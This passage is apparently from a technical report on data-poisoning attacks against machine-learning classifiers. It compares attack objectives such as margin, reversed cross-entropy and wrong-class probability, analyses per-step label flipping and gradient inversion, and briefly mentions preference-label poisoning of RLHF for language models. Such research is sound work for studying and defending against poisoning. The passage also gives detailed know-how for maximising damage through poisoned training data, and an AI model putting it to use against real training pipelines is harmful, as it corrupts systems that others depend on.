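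The paper's appendix gives a worked example of an attack. A linear classifier takes two features and gives the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$ to three classes. The input $(0, -1)$ has scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8. Within that distance, cross-entropy is highest at $(0, -0.2)$, where it is 0.97. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct, because both wrong classes gain probability together and neither overtakes the correct class. If the attacker instead moves the input diagonally, to about $(0.57, -0.43)$, the scores become 0.43, $-0.57$ and 0.57, and the classifier predicts the third class, even though the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

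Robey and colleagues conclude that the defender should minimise an upper bound on the error and the attacker should maximise a lower bound. For a single input they find something better than a bound. The attacker maximises the lead of the best wrong class $j$ over the correct class $y$:

$$\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert \le \epsilon}\; \max_{j \ne y}\; \big[ f_j(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta) \big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the input, $\epsilon$ is now the largest permitted size of that change, and $f_j$ is the score of class $j$. If the maximum is positive, the attacker has found an error, and if it is negative, no permitted change causes one. This margin objective therefore has the same solution as the error count but also has usable gradients. In practice the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result.

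The margin objective was tested on CIFAR-10 against a network trained to resist such attacks. At the network's best checkpoint, ten steps on the margin objective left 43.6% of test images correctly classified, compared with 46.7% after ten steps on cross-entropy and 45.9% after forty. But the margin search repeats its ten steps for every wrong class, so it takes more computation than forty steps on cross-entropy. At the network's last checkpoint, the margin objective had no advantage, leaving 40.2% of images correctly classified, compared with 39.5% after forty steps on cross-entropy.

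### What carries over to poisoning

The argument about the upper bound applies unchanged to poisoning, because it doesn't depend on whether the attacker changes the test input or the training data. The margin objective carries over only to a poisoner who wants an error on one particular input. This attacker can maximise the lead of a wrong class on that input after training, and succeeds if the lead is positive.

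With one input and two classes, maximising an ordinary surrogate loss is enough to find an error if one is possible. These losses never increase as the margin grows, so the lowest margin the attacker can reach also gives the highest loss. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) solves the attacker's maximisation exactly in this case for linear classifiers.

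An indiscriminate poisoner changes one model and measures the damage as the average loss over many examples. A big drop in the margin of one example can outweigh higher margins on all the others, so the average loss can rise while the number of errors falls. This can happen with two classes and a linear classifier.

### Three models and a hundred examples

The example below and the derivations in the rest of this section are original to this report. Suppose an attacker can produce any of three models and scores each on the same 100 clean examples.

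| Model | Margins | Errors | Mean hinge loss | Mean logistic loss (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at −200, 99 at +5 | 1% | 2.01 | 2.89 |
| B | 30 at −0.1, 70 at +5 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 100 at +0.1 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The models rank A, C, B under both losses, so an attacker who maximises either loss considers the most damaging model the worst choice. All of these averages satisfy the upper bound.

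Model A has a high loss because one extreme example has a hinge loss of 201, which outweighs the losses on all the others. Model C has no extreme examples, but its loss is high because all its predictions are barely right, and a surrogate loss assigns almost the same value to a barely right prediction as to a barely wrong one.

Robey and colleagues' margin objective doesn't help if the attacker averages it over the examples. With two classes, this average is the mean of $-m$, which is −2.95 for A, −3.47 for B and −0.10 for C, so model B again comes last.

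### Losses that lie below the error

An attacker who wants a guarantee needs a loss that never exceeds the 0-1 error, and any surrogate that learners use can supply one. Reversing an example's label changes the sign of its margin, so right predictions become errors and errors become right predictions. An upper limit on the errors under reversed labels is therefore also a lower limit on the errors under the true labels:

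$$\mathbb{1}[m \le 0] \;\ge\; 1 - \ell(-m)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[m \le 0]$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and $\ell$ is any loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 error. At a margin of exactly zero the left side is 1 and the right side is at most 0, so the inequality holds there too. The hinge loss and the base-2 logistic loss give

$$1 - \max(0, 1+m) = \min(1, -m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \log_2(1 + e^{m})$$

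Maximising the second expression is the same as minimising $\log(1+e^{m})$, the ordinary logistic loss of an example with its label reversed, so the attacker minimises cross-entropy on clean data with the wrong labels. The error-specific attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues already uses this *reversed cross-entropy* when there are two classes and the attacker flips every validation label. Robey and colleagues also mention work by Mianjy and Arora on test-time attacks in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy.

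With more than two classes, let $p_c$ be the probability of the most likely wrong class. If the prediction is right, $p_c$ is at most one half, so $1 + \log_2 p_c$ is at most zero and the lower bound still holds. The bound fails if the attacker uses the total probability of all wrong classes instead. In the output $z_A$ with ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the wrong classes have a total probability of 0.89, and $1 + \log_2 0.89$ is 0.83 although the model makes no error. The most likely wrong class has a probability of only 0.10, which gives −2.32.

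### Where each loss directs the attacker's effort

An attacker who follows gradients chooses each step using the slope of the loss, not by comparing finished models. The slope determines how much the attacker gains by slightly lowering each example's margin. The table gives this gain at four margins, using natural logarithms for the two logistic forms. The last column is for an objective discussed below, the probability $1/(1+e^{m})$ that the model gives to the wrong class.

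| Margin | Hinge | Logistic | $\min(1,-m)$ | Reversed cross-entropy | Wrong-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| +5 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At any given margin, the slopes of the logistic loss and reversed cross-entropy add up to 1 in magnitude. The logistic loss gives the most weight to examples that are already misclassified, where lowering the margin further adds no errors, while reversed cross-entropy gives the most weight to examples that are still classified correctly.

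The one-feature spam filter shows how this can affect an attacker's search. Suppose its trained weight is $w = 5$ and the attacker's validation set has 99 emails with $yx = 1$ and one spam email with an unusual score of −40. The margins are then those of model A. Only the unusual email contributes to the hinge loss, and its loss of $1 + 40w$ grows with $w$. The attacker therefore follows the gradient and raises the weight, which increases the margins of the 99 correctly classified emails. A weight of −5 would cause 99 errors and a much higher average hinge loss of 5.94, but the search starts by moving away from it.

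With $\min(1, -m)$, the unusual email contributes a constant 1, so it does not affect the gradient. The other emails contribute $-w$ each, so the attacker lowers $w$. The objective rises until $w = -1$, where the filter gets 99 emails wrong. The objective is 0.59 at that point, which guarantees an error rate of at least 59%.

The same unbounded losses also make learners sensitive to outliers. In *Stochastic coordinate descent for 01 loss and its sensitivity to adversarial attacks*, Xie, Xue and Roshan plot six points in two well-separated classes and add one distant point with the wrong label. The boundary that minimises the hinge or logistic loss tilts towards the distant point and misclassifies several training points, while the boundary that minimises the 0-1 error can stay where it was. An outlier in the attacker's validation set can mislead the attacker in a similar way.

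### Evidence from attacks with a shared budget

Researchers have measured this waste of effort in attacks on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their features and links. In *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the attacker adds or removes a few per cent of the links before training. The attacker has one budget for the whole graph and wants to cause as many wrong predictions as possible.

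If the model gives a node's original class a probability of $p$, the derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to $p$ has size $1/p$. A node at $p = 0.1$ therefore gets a weight of 10, four times the weight of a node at 0.4. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two linked nodes. The attacker removes a link, which lowers the probability of the original class from 0.7 to 0.2 for one node and to 0.6 for the other. With two classes, the first node is now misclassified, so the attacker should turn to the second, but the cross-entropy gradient still gives more weight to the first.

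Their remedy removes the weight $1/p$, so the attacker minimises $p$ itself. With two classes, this is the same as maximising the wrong-class probability in the table above, whose slope is largest at the decision boundary. The next table gives the accuracy after each attack changed 5% of the links. Meta-Self is an earlier attack that uses cross-entropy.

| Graph | No attack | Meta-Self | Liu and colleagues |
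|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Polblogs | 95.4% | 75.8% | 69.5% |

In these tests the victim model was a graph network of the same general type as the attacker's stand-in model. The new attack usually did more damage against other types too, but in one case it led by only 0.2 points, and in another Meta-Self did 1.9 points more damage. The loss may not explain the whole gain, because the attacks also use different derivatives. Meta-Self differentiates through the training of the stand-in model, whereas Liu and colleagues, in their equations, differentiate a model that is already trained. Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence for their explanation. After the Meta-Self attack, many nodes had a very high or very low $p$, as would happen if the attacker kept targeting the same nodes. Their own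 attack left fewer nodes at both extremes.

The same problem appears in attacks on image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel and the attacker wants a single change to the image to make the model misclassify as many pixels as possible. *TsallisPGD* (2026) notes that a small group of already misclassified pixels can dominate the mean cross-entropy. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) replaces cross-entropy with other losses, including one whose gradient shrinks on badly misclassified pixels and others that leave out misclassified pixels. Its attacks lowered pixel accuracy further than the best earlier attacks in 15 of 18 comparisons and matched them in the other three.

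### Lower bounds have their own blind spot

Losses that lie below the error would seem to be the natural choice for a poisoner, but they do badly on the three models.

| Attack objective | A | B | C | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | B |
| $\min(1, -m)$ | −4.94 | −3.47 | −0.10 | C |
| $1 - \log_2(1+e^{m})$ | −6.15 | −4.34 | −0.07 | C |
| Wrong-class probability | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.48 | C |
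| $\min(1, -m)$, but at least 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | B |

An attacker who maximises either lower bound chooses model C, which makes no errors. Both bounds hold for all three models, but a lower bound on an error rate gives no information when it is negative. If the mean of $\min(1,-m)$ were positive, say 0.2, the error rate would be at least 20%.

Getting the mean above zero is difficult because a misclassified example adds at most 1, while a correctly classified one subtracts its whole margin. With 30% errors, the mean is positive only if the correctly classified examples have an average margin below 0.43. If their average margin is 1, more than half of the examples must be misclassified. An attacker who raises the error rate from 2% to 20% will therefore usually have no guarantee. Even a positive mean can greatly understate the damage. For the poisoned spam filter with $w = -0.125$, the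 mean is 0.19, although the filter misclassifies all four clean emails.

Still, model C may be a useful intermediate point in an attacker's search. All its examples are close to the boundary, so a small further shift could turn all 100 into errors. But the attacker needs enough poison left to cause that shift, because model C itself makes no errors.

The last objective in the table removes the negative values by clipping $-m$ to the range from 0 to 1. It never exceeds the 0-1 error and ranks all three models correctly. But it is flat for margins above 0 or below −1, where all the examples of models A and C lie, so those models give the attacker no gradient to follow. Model B has a gradient only from its 30 wrong examples, and following it makes them more wrong without necessarily adding new errors.

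A smooth curve can be a compromise between matching the error count and keeping a usable gradient. The wrong-class probability has a slope at every margin, but the table shows it is highest for model C. If the attacker makes the curve steeper by using $1/(1+e^{20m})$, the three values become 0.01, 0.26 and 0.12, and B comes first, but the slope at a margin of 5 is then practically zero. A steeper curve comes closer to the error count but leaves fewer examples with a usable gradient.

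Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) also found this trade-off in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. They attacked trained graph networks at test time, so their attacker did not have to anticipate retraining. In some runs the cross-entropy rose steadily while accuracy fell briefly and then recovered almost to its original level. They argue that a good attack loss should ignore nodes that are already misclassified and favour correctly classified nodes close to the decision boundary. They prove that a greedy attacker with such a loss causes the most errors possible, under the simplifying assumptions that attacked nodes don't influence each other and that the perturbation needed to flip a node's prediction depends only on its margin.

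On the Cora ML graph, the greedy attack with different losses left a standard graph network with these accuracies:

| Attack loss | 5% of links changed | 10% of links changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 73.6% |
| Log-probability of the most likely wrong class | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Cross-entropy on correctly classified nodes only | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Tanh of the margin | 71.7% | 65.3% |

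The second loss is the multi-class form of reversed cross-entropy. It did slightly less damage than ordinary cross-entropy at 5% and slightly more at 10%. The lack of a clear gain is consistent with its slope being largest on confidently classified nodes, which a small budget may be unable to flip. Leaving out misclassified nodes worked much better, because cross-entropy then gives the most weight to the correctly classified nodes with the lowest confidence.

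That advantage almost vanished when Geisler and colleagues switched to projected gradient descent. This method gives each possible change to the graph a weight, raises the weights along the gradient, and then lowers them all to stay within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, it no longer contributes to the gradient, so the weights of the changes that caused the error only fall. After a few steps the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle can repeat.

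The tanh loss avoids this because it still increases slightly as a misclassified node moves further from the boundary. With two classes, it is equivalent to the wrong-class probability with the margin doubled, so Liu and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues used almost the same curve. Geisler and colleagues found it strongest for projected attacks with small budgets. With larger budgets, a loss that directs more of the attack at confidently classified nodes could be stronger.

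The attacker needs gradients only to search. To choose between finished attacks, for example after several random restarts, the attacker can count errors on the validation set. The attacker would then choose B over A and C if the search had found all three, but counting errors doesn't help if the surrogate led every search away from B.

### Do penalties and bounded features remove the mismatch?

Someone who favours the usual objective could object that a margin of −200 is unrealistic, because learners penalise large parameters and many systems accept only features within a fixed range.

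For a linear classifier without an offset, the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ limits the size of the margins. At the trained weights, the average hinge loss plus this penalty can't exceed their sum at $w = 0$, which is 1. Hinge loss is never negative, so $\lVert w \rVert \le 1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, every margin lies between $-M$ and $M$, where $M = R/\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, $M$ is 10, which rules out model A.

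A limit on the margins also gives the attacker a guarantee. A wrong example now has a hinge loss of at most $1 + M$, and a right one has less than 1. If the mean hinge loss on clean data is $H$, then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{H - 1}{M}$$

With $M = 10$, a mean hinge loss of 2.01 requires at least 10.1% errors. With $M = 200$, as in model A, the same loss requires only 0.5%. Strong penalties and tight limits on the features therefore make the hinge loss a better guide for the attacker.

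But the guarantee holds only when the mean hinge loss exceeds 1, and bounded margins do not prevent the confusion between B and C. Bao and colleagues use feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length exactly 1, so all margins lie between −1 and 1. In that range the hinge loss is $1 - m$ and the lower bound $\min(1,-m)$ is $-m$. These differ by a constant, so an attacker gains nothing by replacing one with the other. A model with margins of −1 on 45 examples and +1 on 55 has a mean hinge loss of 0.90, the same as model C, but it makes 45 errors while C makes none.

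The attack on Spambase by Costa and colleagues also had penalties and bounded features. Adding more poison kept raising the loss but hardly lowered accuracy further.

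## Flipping labels to turn the gradient at each training step

A bilevel attacker has to predict the outcome of a whole training run. An attacker who can interfere during training has an easier problem, because changing a label has a simple effect on the next update that can be calculated exactly. This attacker can optimise the direction of the update instead of the finished model.

Abdessamad El-Kabid and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi study an attacker who flips labels during training in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. In each round of training, a server collects examples from several sources, averages their gradients and takes one step. The attacker intercepts a share $k$ of the examples and may flip at most a share $b$ of their labels, so the flips make up at most $kb$ of the batch. The attacker sees the current parameters before each round and chooses new flips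 every time.

### One score per example

For logistic regression it is easier here to write the labels as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. Let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so that the model gives class 1 a probability of $\sigma(w^\top x)$. The gradient of the logistic loss on one example is $(\sigma(w^\top x) - y)\,x$. If the attacker submits the labels $\tilde y_i$, the server computes

$$g(\tilde y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - \tilde y_i\big)\, x_i$$

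and changes the weights by $-\eta\, g(\tilde y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker picks a reference direction $\Delta$ and makes the inner product $\langle \Delta, g(\tilde y)\rangle$ as small as possible, so that the update moves the weights along $\Delta$ as far as the flips allow. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi consider two directions:

$$\Delta = g^H \;\;\text{(untargeted)}, \qquad \Delta = w^{\text{target}} - w \;\;\text{(targeted)}$$

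Here $g^H$ is the gradient with all labels correct. The untargeted attacker pushes the weights in a direction that increases the clean loss, and the targeted attacker pushes them towards a parameter vector chosen in advance. An attacker who must choose all the data before training can also have this second goal.

The labels enter the inner product only through the term $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tilde y_i\, \Delta^\top x_i$. With the score $s_i = -\Delta^\top x_i$, the attacker's problem becomes

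$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \sum_{i \in K} s_i\, \tilde y_i \qquad \text{with at most } \lfloor b\,|K| \rfloor \text{ changed labels,}$$

where $K$ is the set of intercepted examples. In the untargeted case, an honest step would change the model's output on example $i$ by exactly $\eta s_i$. A positive score therefore marks an example whose output honest training would raise, and the attacker would like to give it the label 0.

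Finding the best labels to flip for a whole training run is NP-hard, but for a single step the attacker can find them by sorting, because each label enters the gradient linearly and separately from the others. This also holds for cross-entropy in a neural network, with the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters in place of $x_i$. With several classes, $\Delta$ has one row per class, and the best new label for an example is the class whose row has the largest inner product with the example's features.

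### The logistic loss, one step at a time

The untargeted objective looks new, but a first-order expansion of the clean loss $L$ gives

$$L\big(w - \eta\, g(\tilde y)\big) \approx L(w) - \eta\,\langle g^H, g(\tilde y)\rangle$$

The smallest inner product therefore gives the highest clean loss after the step, ignoring terms in $\eta^2$. As in Costa and colleagues' attack, this attacker maximises the logistic loss on clean data, but after one step rather than at the end of training.

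The paper's first version, from February 2025, describes a loss function that the attacker optimises. Later versions describe a constrained optimisation problem that the attacker solves in each round. This is more accurate because the learner's loss function stays the same and the attacker only chooses labels that give a bad gradient.

The expansion works for any differentiable attack objective $A$ if the attacker sets $\Delta = \nabla A$. The targeted direction is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\lVert w - w^{\text{target}}\rVert^2$. An attacker could instead use the gradient of reversed cross-entropy or of the wrong-class probability without changing the rest of the method. With $g^H$, the examples that are already misclassified again count most.

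El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi would ideally maximise the clean validation loss after the last round. Because that loss depends on every later choice of labels, they optimise one step at a time instead. Their objective is a proxy for the final loss, which is in turn a proxy for the number of errors.

### Which labels to flip

Flipping the label of example $i$ lowers the sum $\sum s_i \tilde y_i$ by a gain $G_i$, which is $s_i$ for a flip from 1 to 0 and $-s_i$ for a flip from 0 to 1. In the untargeted case, $\eta G_i$ is the amount by which a step with unflipped labels would raise the margin of example $i$. Flips within a step don't interact, so the attacker should choose the examples with the largest positive gains.

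The rule printed in the May 2025 version is instead to flip the examples with the smallest $s_i$ first. Suppose the attacker handles three examples and may flip one label. With the clean labels, the sum is 4.

| Score $s_i$ | Clean label | Gain $G_i$ | Sum after flipping this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Following the printed rule, the attacker flips the example with a score of −3 and gets a sum of 1. Flipping the example with a score of 4 instead gives 0, which is better.

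The proof in the appendix relies on the rearrangement inequality, which gives the best way to pair two fixed lists of numbers. With a fixed number of 1s, the sum is smallest when the 1s go to the examples with the smallest scores. In the table, that arrangement is (1, 0, 0), with a sum of −3, but reaching it takes two flips. A single flip also changes the number of 1s, which no rearrangement can do. The inequality therefore doesn't prove that the rule is optimal under a flip budget, and the three examples show that the rule isn't optimal. The rule is correct if all the intercepted examples have the label 0.

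In a later, peer-reviewed version, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi rank examples by gain, the improvement over the clean label. Their claim of optimality holds for this rule, but only for a single step and only if the server averages the gradients. If the experiments in the earlier version used the rule printed there, a better choice of flips might have done more damage.

In one special case, ranking by gain is also optimal for the finished model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers an SVM whose constant $C$ is so small that its output on a test input is a sum with one term per training label. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so an attacker can change the prediction with the fewest flips by starting with the labels whose terms most strongly support the current prediction.

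### Why a few flips can reverse a step

Let $p_i$ again be the probability that the model gives to the wrong class for example $i$, judged by its clean label. Substituting the gains into the untargeted objective gives

$$N\,\langle g^H, g(\tilde y)\rangle = \sum_{i} p_i\, G_i \;-\! \sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} G_i$$

The update works against the honest direction once the total gain of the flipped examples exceeds the sum of all gains in the batch, each weighted by its $p_i$. An untrained model has $p_i = 0.5$ everywhere, so the flipped examples must account for more than half of the total gain. As the model becomes accurate and confident, the $p_i$ shrink and much smaller gains are enough.

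The spam filter with emails at $x = 2, 1, -1$ and $-2$ shows the difference. At $w = 0$, the gradient with the correct labels is −0.75. If the attacker flips the label of the email at $x = 2$, the gradient becomes −0.25 and training only slows down. If the attacker also flips the label at $x = -2$, the gradient becomes +0.25 and the weight moves the wrong way. Under the rule of May 2025, the attacker would instead flip the labels at $x = -2$ and $x = -1$, which makes the gradient exactly zero.

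At $w = 3$, where the filter is confident about all four emails, the gradient on the true labels is −0.026. Flipping one label changes it to +0.474, which is about 18 times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign.

But this reversal doesn't last. If the attacker flips one label in every round, the weight settles at about 0.42, where the flipped email's gradient cancels the gradients of the other three. The average clean loss there is 0.43, compared with 0.026 at $w = 3$. Like model C in the previous section, the filter is unsure but still classifies every email correctly. Choosing again in each round doesn't help the attacker here, since permanently flipping the email at $x = 2$ would lead to the same weight.

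Flipping one label changes the sum of the gradients by $x_i$, so if no feature vector is longer than $R$, reversing a step takes more than $N\lVert g^H\rVert / R$ flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves a similar limit for attackers who flip human preference labels used to tune language models. There, the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to the length of the gradient the attacker has to cancel.

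### Measured damage and what it assumes

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi first tested the attack on logistic regression, using only the 0s and 1s from MNIST and averaging the results over six runs. Flipping 0.1% of the labels at each training step lowered accuracy by about 6%. Flipping near 25% left some models no better than random guessing.

These percentages apply to each step. The attacker receives a new random subset in every epoch and can flip different labels each time. Over 100 epochs, an attacker with a budget of 0.1% could therefore flip the labels of up to 10% of the examples at some point, although no more than 0.1% of the labels are wrong at once. This budget isn't comparable to that of an attacker who changes 0.1% of a data set before training.

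For the same $kb$, access to more of the batch can do more damage than being allowed to flip a larger share of the labels handled. Suppose $kb$ is 5%. An attacker who handles 5% of the batch and may flip all of those labels has hardly any choice about which examples to flip. An attacker who handles half the batch and may flip a tenth of those labels makes as many flips but can pick the examples with the highest gains from a pool ten times as large.

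In the later version, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi extend the experiments to more classes and to small neural networks. They report that altering 5% of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and that chosen flips do substantially more damage than the same number of random ones. The attack also worked when the server replaced the average with the median of each gradient coordinate, or with a mean that leaves out extreme values. Against these defences it was nearly as effective as *Little is Enough*, a well-known attack in which the attacker sends made-up gradients instead of data.

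El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi call their attacker weak because it can change so little, but it sees the model at every step and can respond at once. Someone who mislabels images for a data set that a company will use months later can do neither. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without access to the model could train a stand-in on the intercepted examples, but they discuss this only as a concept.

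### Choosing the flips before training

*Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2021) also uses gradients to choose labels, but its attacker fixes all the flips before the victim starts training. These gradients are derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's output rather than its parameters. For the logistic loss, the size of this derivative is $p_i$, so a small gradient means a confident and correct prediction.

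The attacker computes these gradients with an ensemble of decision trees and so doesn't need the victim's model. The candidates for flipping make up no more than 50 to 70% of the training set. Most have small gradients, and a few are chosen at random from the examples with larger gradients. In the spam filter, the emails at 2 and −2 have both the smallest gradients and the largest gains, so Vasu and colleagues' filter and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's ranking would favour the same emails. In general the two methods can favour different examples, because $G_i$ depends on an example's features and not directly on $p_i$.

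To choose among the candidates, the attacker looks for labels that the clean model fits badly and the poisoned model fits well. The attacker trains a stand-in classifier, flips the most promising labels, retrains, and repeats. Each time, the attacker ranks the examples by

$$\big[\ell_{\text{poisoned}}(-y_i) - \ell_{\text{clean}}(-y_i)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{poisoned}}(y_i) - \ell_{\text{clean}}(y_i)\big]$$

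and flips those with the most negative values. The subscripts show which model produces the loss, and $-y_i$ is the flipped label. For the logistic loss, the expression simplifies to the example's margin under the poisoned model minus its margin under the clean one. The attacker therefore flips the labels of examples whose margins have already fallen most, which reinforces the damage of earlier rounds. Finally, the attacker keeps the set of flips with the highest validation loss.

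The table shows the error rates of logistic regression on five of the six data sets. It omits the sixth, a collection of malware, on which the clean model already had an error rate of 41%. The baseline is a label-flipping attack from 2017 that uses projected gradient ascent. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes that attack as effective even against linear models that the attacker doesn't know.

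| Data set | No flips | Baseline, 10% | Vasu et al., 10% | Baseline, 30% | Vasu et al., 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 6.8% | 16.7% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 45.5% |
| Wine | 1.5% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| Skin | 8.3% | 23.4% | 15.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Banknotes | 1.9% | 9.3% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 53.5% |
| Australian credit | 12.2% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 30.6% | 54.5% |

Vasu and colleagues' attack raises the error by 7 to 13 percentage points when it flips 10% of the labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker causes a loss of about 6% by flipping 0.1% of the labels per step. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the second attacker's ability to watch training and respond.

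### Making a gradient to order

An attacker who also controls the features can produce many more gradients than one who only flips labels. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) states in its *gradient inversion lemma* that, for linear and logistic regression, an attacker can choose a single example to produce any desired gradient $g$ at any weights $w$.

For linear regression with the loss $\tfrac12(w^\top x - y)^2$, this is easy to check. The gradient is $(w^\top x - y)\,x$, and the choice $x = g$, $y = w^\top g - 1$ gives exactly $g$. For logistic regression, Hoang gives the example $x = g/\sigma(w^\top g)$ with the label 0. Its true gradient is

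$$\sigma(w^\top x)\,x = \frac{\sigma\big(w^\top g / \sigma(w^\top g)\big)}{\sigma(w^\top g)}\; g$$

The fraction equals 1 only if $w^\top g = 0$. If $w^\top g = 1$, for instance, it is 1.09, so the gradient has the right direction but is 9% too long.

The attacker can correct the length by using $x = c\,g$, where $c$ is a positive number that satisfies $c\,\sigma(c\, w^\top g) = 1$. Such a $c$ exists when $w^\top g$ is at least about −0.278. Below that value, no single example with either label has gradient $g$, so the lemma as stated is false for logistic regression.

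The exception concerns gradients that would make the weights larger in the direction they already point. Only a correctly classified example moves the weights that way, and this effect weakens as the model becomes more confident about the example. For a correctly classified example with margin $m$, $-w^\top g$ equals $m/(1+e^m)$, which never exceeds 0.278.

Hoang uses the lemma to argue that a single poisoned example can make any chosen weights the minimum of the training loss. This can fail badly for logistic regression. Suppose an attacker wants the spam filter to end at $w = -1$, where it misclassifies all four emails. At that weight, the gradients of the clean emails sum to −4.99, so the gradients of the poisoned emails must sum to +4.99. Each poisoned email can contribute at most 0.28, even if its score can take any value, so the attacker needs at least 18. The attacker could still make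 the filter misclassify every email by adding one poisoned email, but only at a weight very close to zero.

Hoang also notes that limits on the features prevent gradient inversion, and gives a rough argument for why label flipping is weaker. With many features, the gradients of honest examples are almost perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker wants to move the model. An attacker who designs the features can align every example with that direction, but one who only flips labels has to use existing examples. Hoang estimates that this makes label flips less harmful by a factor of about $\sqrt{D}$ for a model with $D$ parameters. The argument assumes that honest features point in all directions equally, which is not true of real images.

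### Imitating a malicious gradient in a neural network

Neural networks have no formula that turns a gradient into an example, so Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, search for suitable images numerically. Their attacker knows the network's weights at each step but not the honest batch, so it estimates the honest gradient from similar data. It then picks a malicious gradient and adjusts a few images until their average gradient is close to the malicious one. The server adds these images to the batch and takes a step, and the attacker repeats the process.

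With $g^a$ as the estimated honest gradient, $g^p$ as the average gradient of the poisoned images and $g^{a \cup p}$ as the gradient of both together, the attacker minimises one of three objectives:

| Attack | Quantity the attacker minimises | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $\cos(g^{a\cup p}, g^a)$ | The update increases the clean loss |
| Orthogonal gradient | $\cos(g^{a\cup p}, g^a)^2$ | Training stalls |
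| Little is Enough | $\lVert g^p - (g^a - z\sigma)\rVert^2$ | Every coordinate shifts away from its honest value |

In the last row, $\sigma$ is the spread of the honest gradients in each coordinate, and the attacker chooses $z$ to move the combined gradient as far as possible. Gradient ascent is the attack most similar to untargeted label flipping, with the cosine in place of the inner product.

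Bouaziz and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, four times per setting. When the attacker could send gradients directly, each of the three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10% with only 1% malicious gradients. This is the accuracy of random guessing for ten classes. When the attacker sent the same percentage of poisoned images instead, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most. Little is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, although all the poisoned images had valid pixel values.

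The objective closest to maximising the clean loss therefore did much less damage than one that specifies a particular wrong gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues don't isolate the reason. The cosine may barely change when 99% of the batch is unpoisoned, which would give the attacker's search little to guide it.

The runs above used plain gradient descent on small batches. With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update, the attacker only slowed training down. The clean network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, in epoch 4. With 20% poison built for Little is Enough, the best was 62.1%, in epoch 22. Gradient ascent did slightly more damage, with a best of 61.2% in epoch 34.

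Bouaziz and colleagues also tried Multi-Krum, a defence that averages only gradients close to many others. With 5% poison, it let through 91% of the images made for Little is Enough and almost none of those made for gradient ascent. The Little is Enough attack drastically reduced accuracy, but it became weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones. Stopping training early also limited the damage.

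Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model a worst case. In their experiments, the attacker builds new images at every step. They leave it to future work to measure the damage when the attacker can do this only a limited number of times.

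## Aiming at a chosen model instead of a loss

An attacker who has to supply all the poison before training can't correct the model step by step. They can instead choose a bad parameter vector in advance, called the *target model*, and look for training data that lead the learner to it.

Splitting the attack into two stages removes one reason for using a surrogate loss. Choosing a target model doesn't require a gradient through the learner's training, so the attacker can collect candidate models by any means, count their errors on clean data and keep the one with the most. Given models A, B and C from the earlier example, this attacker picks B, which ranked last under both surrogate losses. But getting the learner to the chosen model may take an enormous amount of poison, or may be impossible.

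### Weights chosen in advance

Mei and Zhu took the idea from machine teaching, where a teacher knows which model a student should learn and designs the lesson to produce it. Their attacker may alter the features of every training example, but its objective penalises larger changes.

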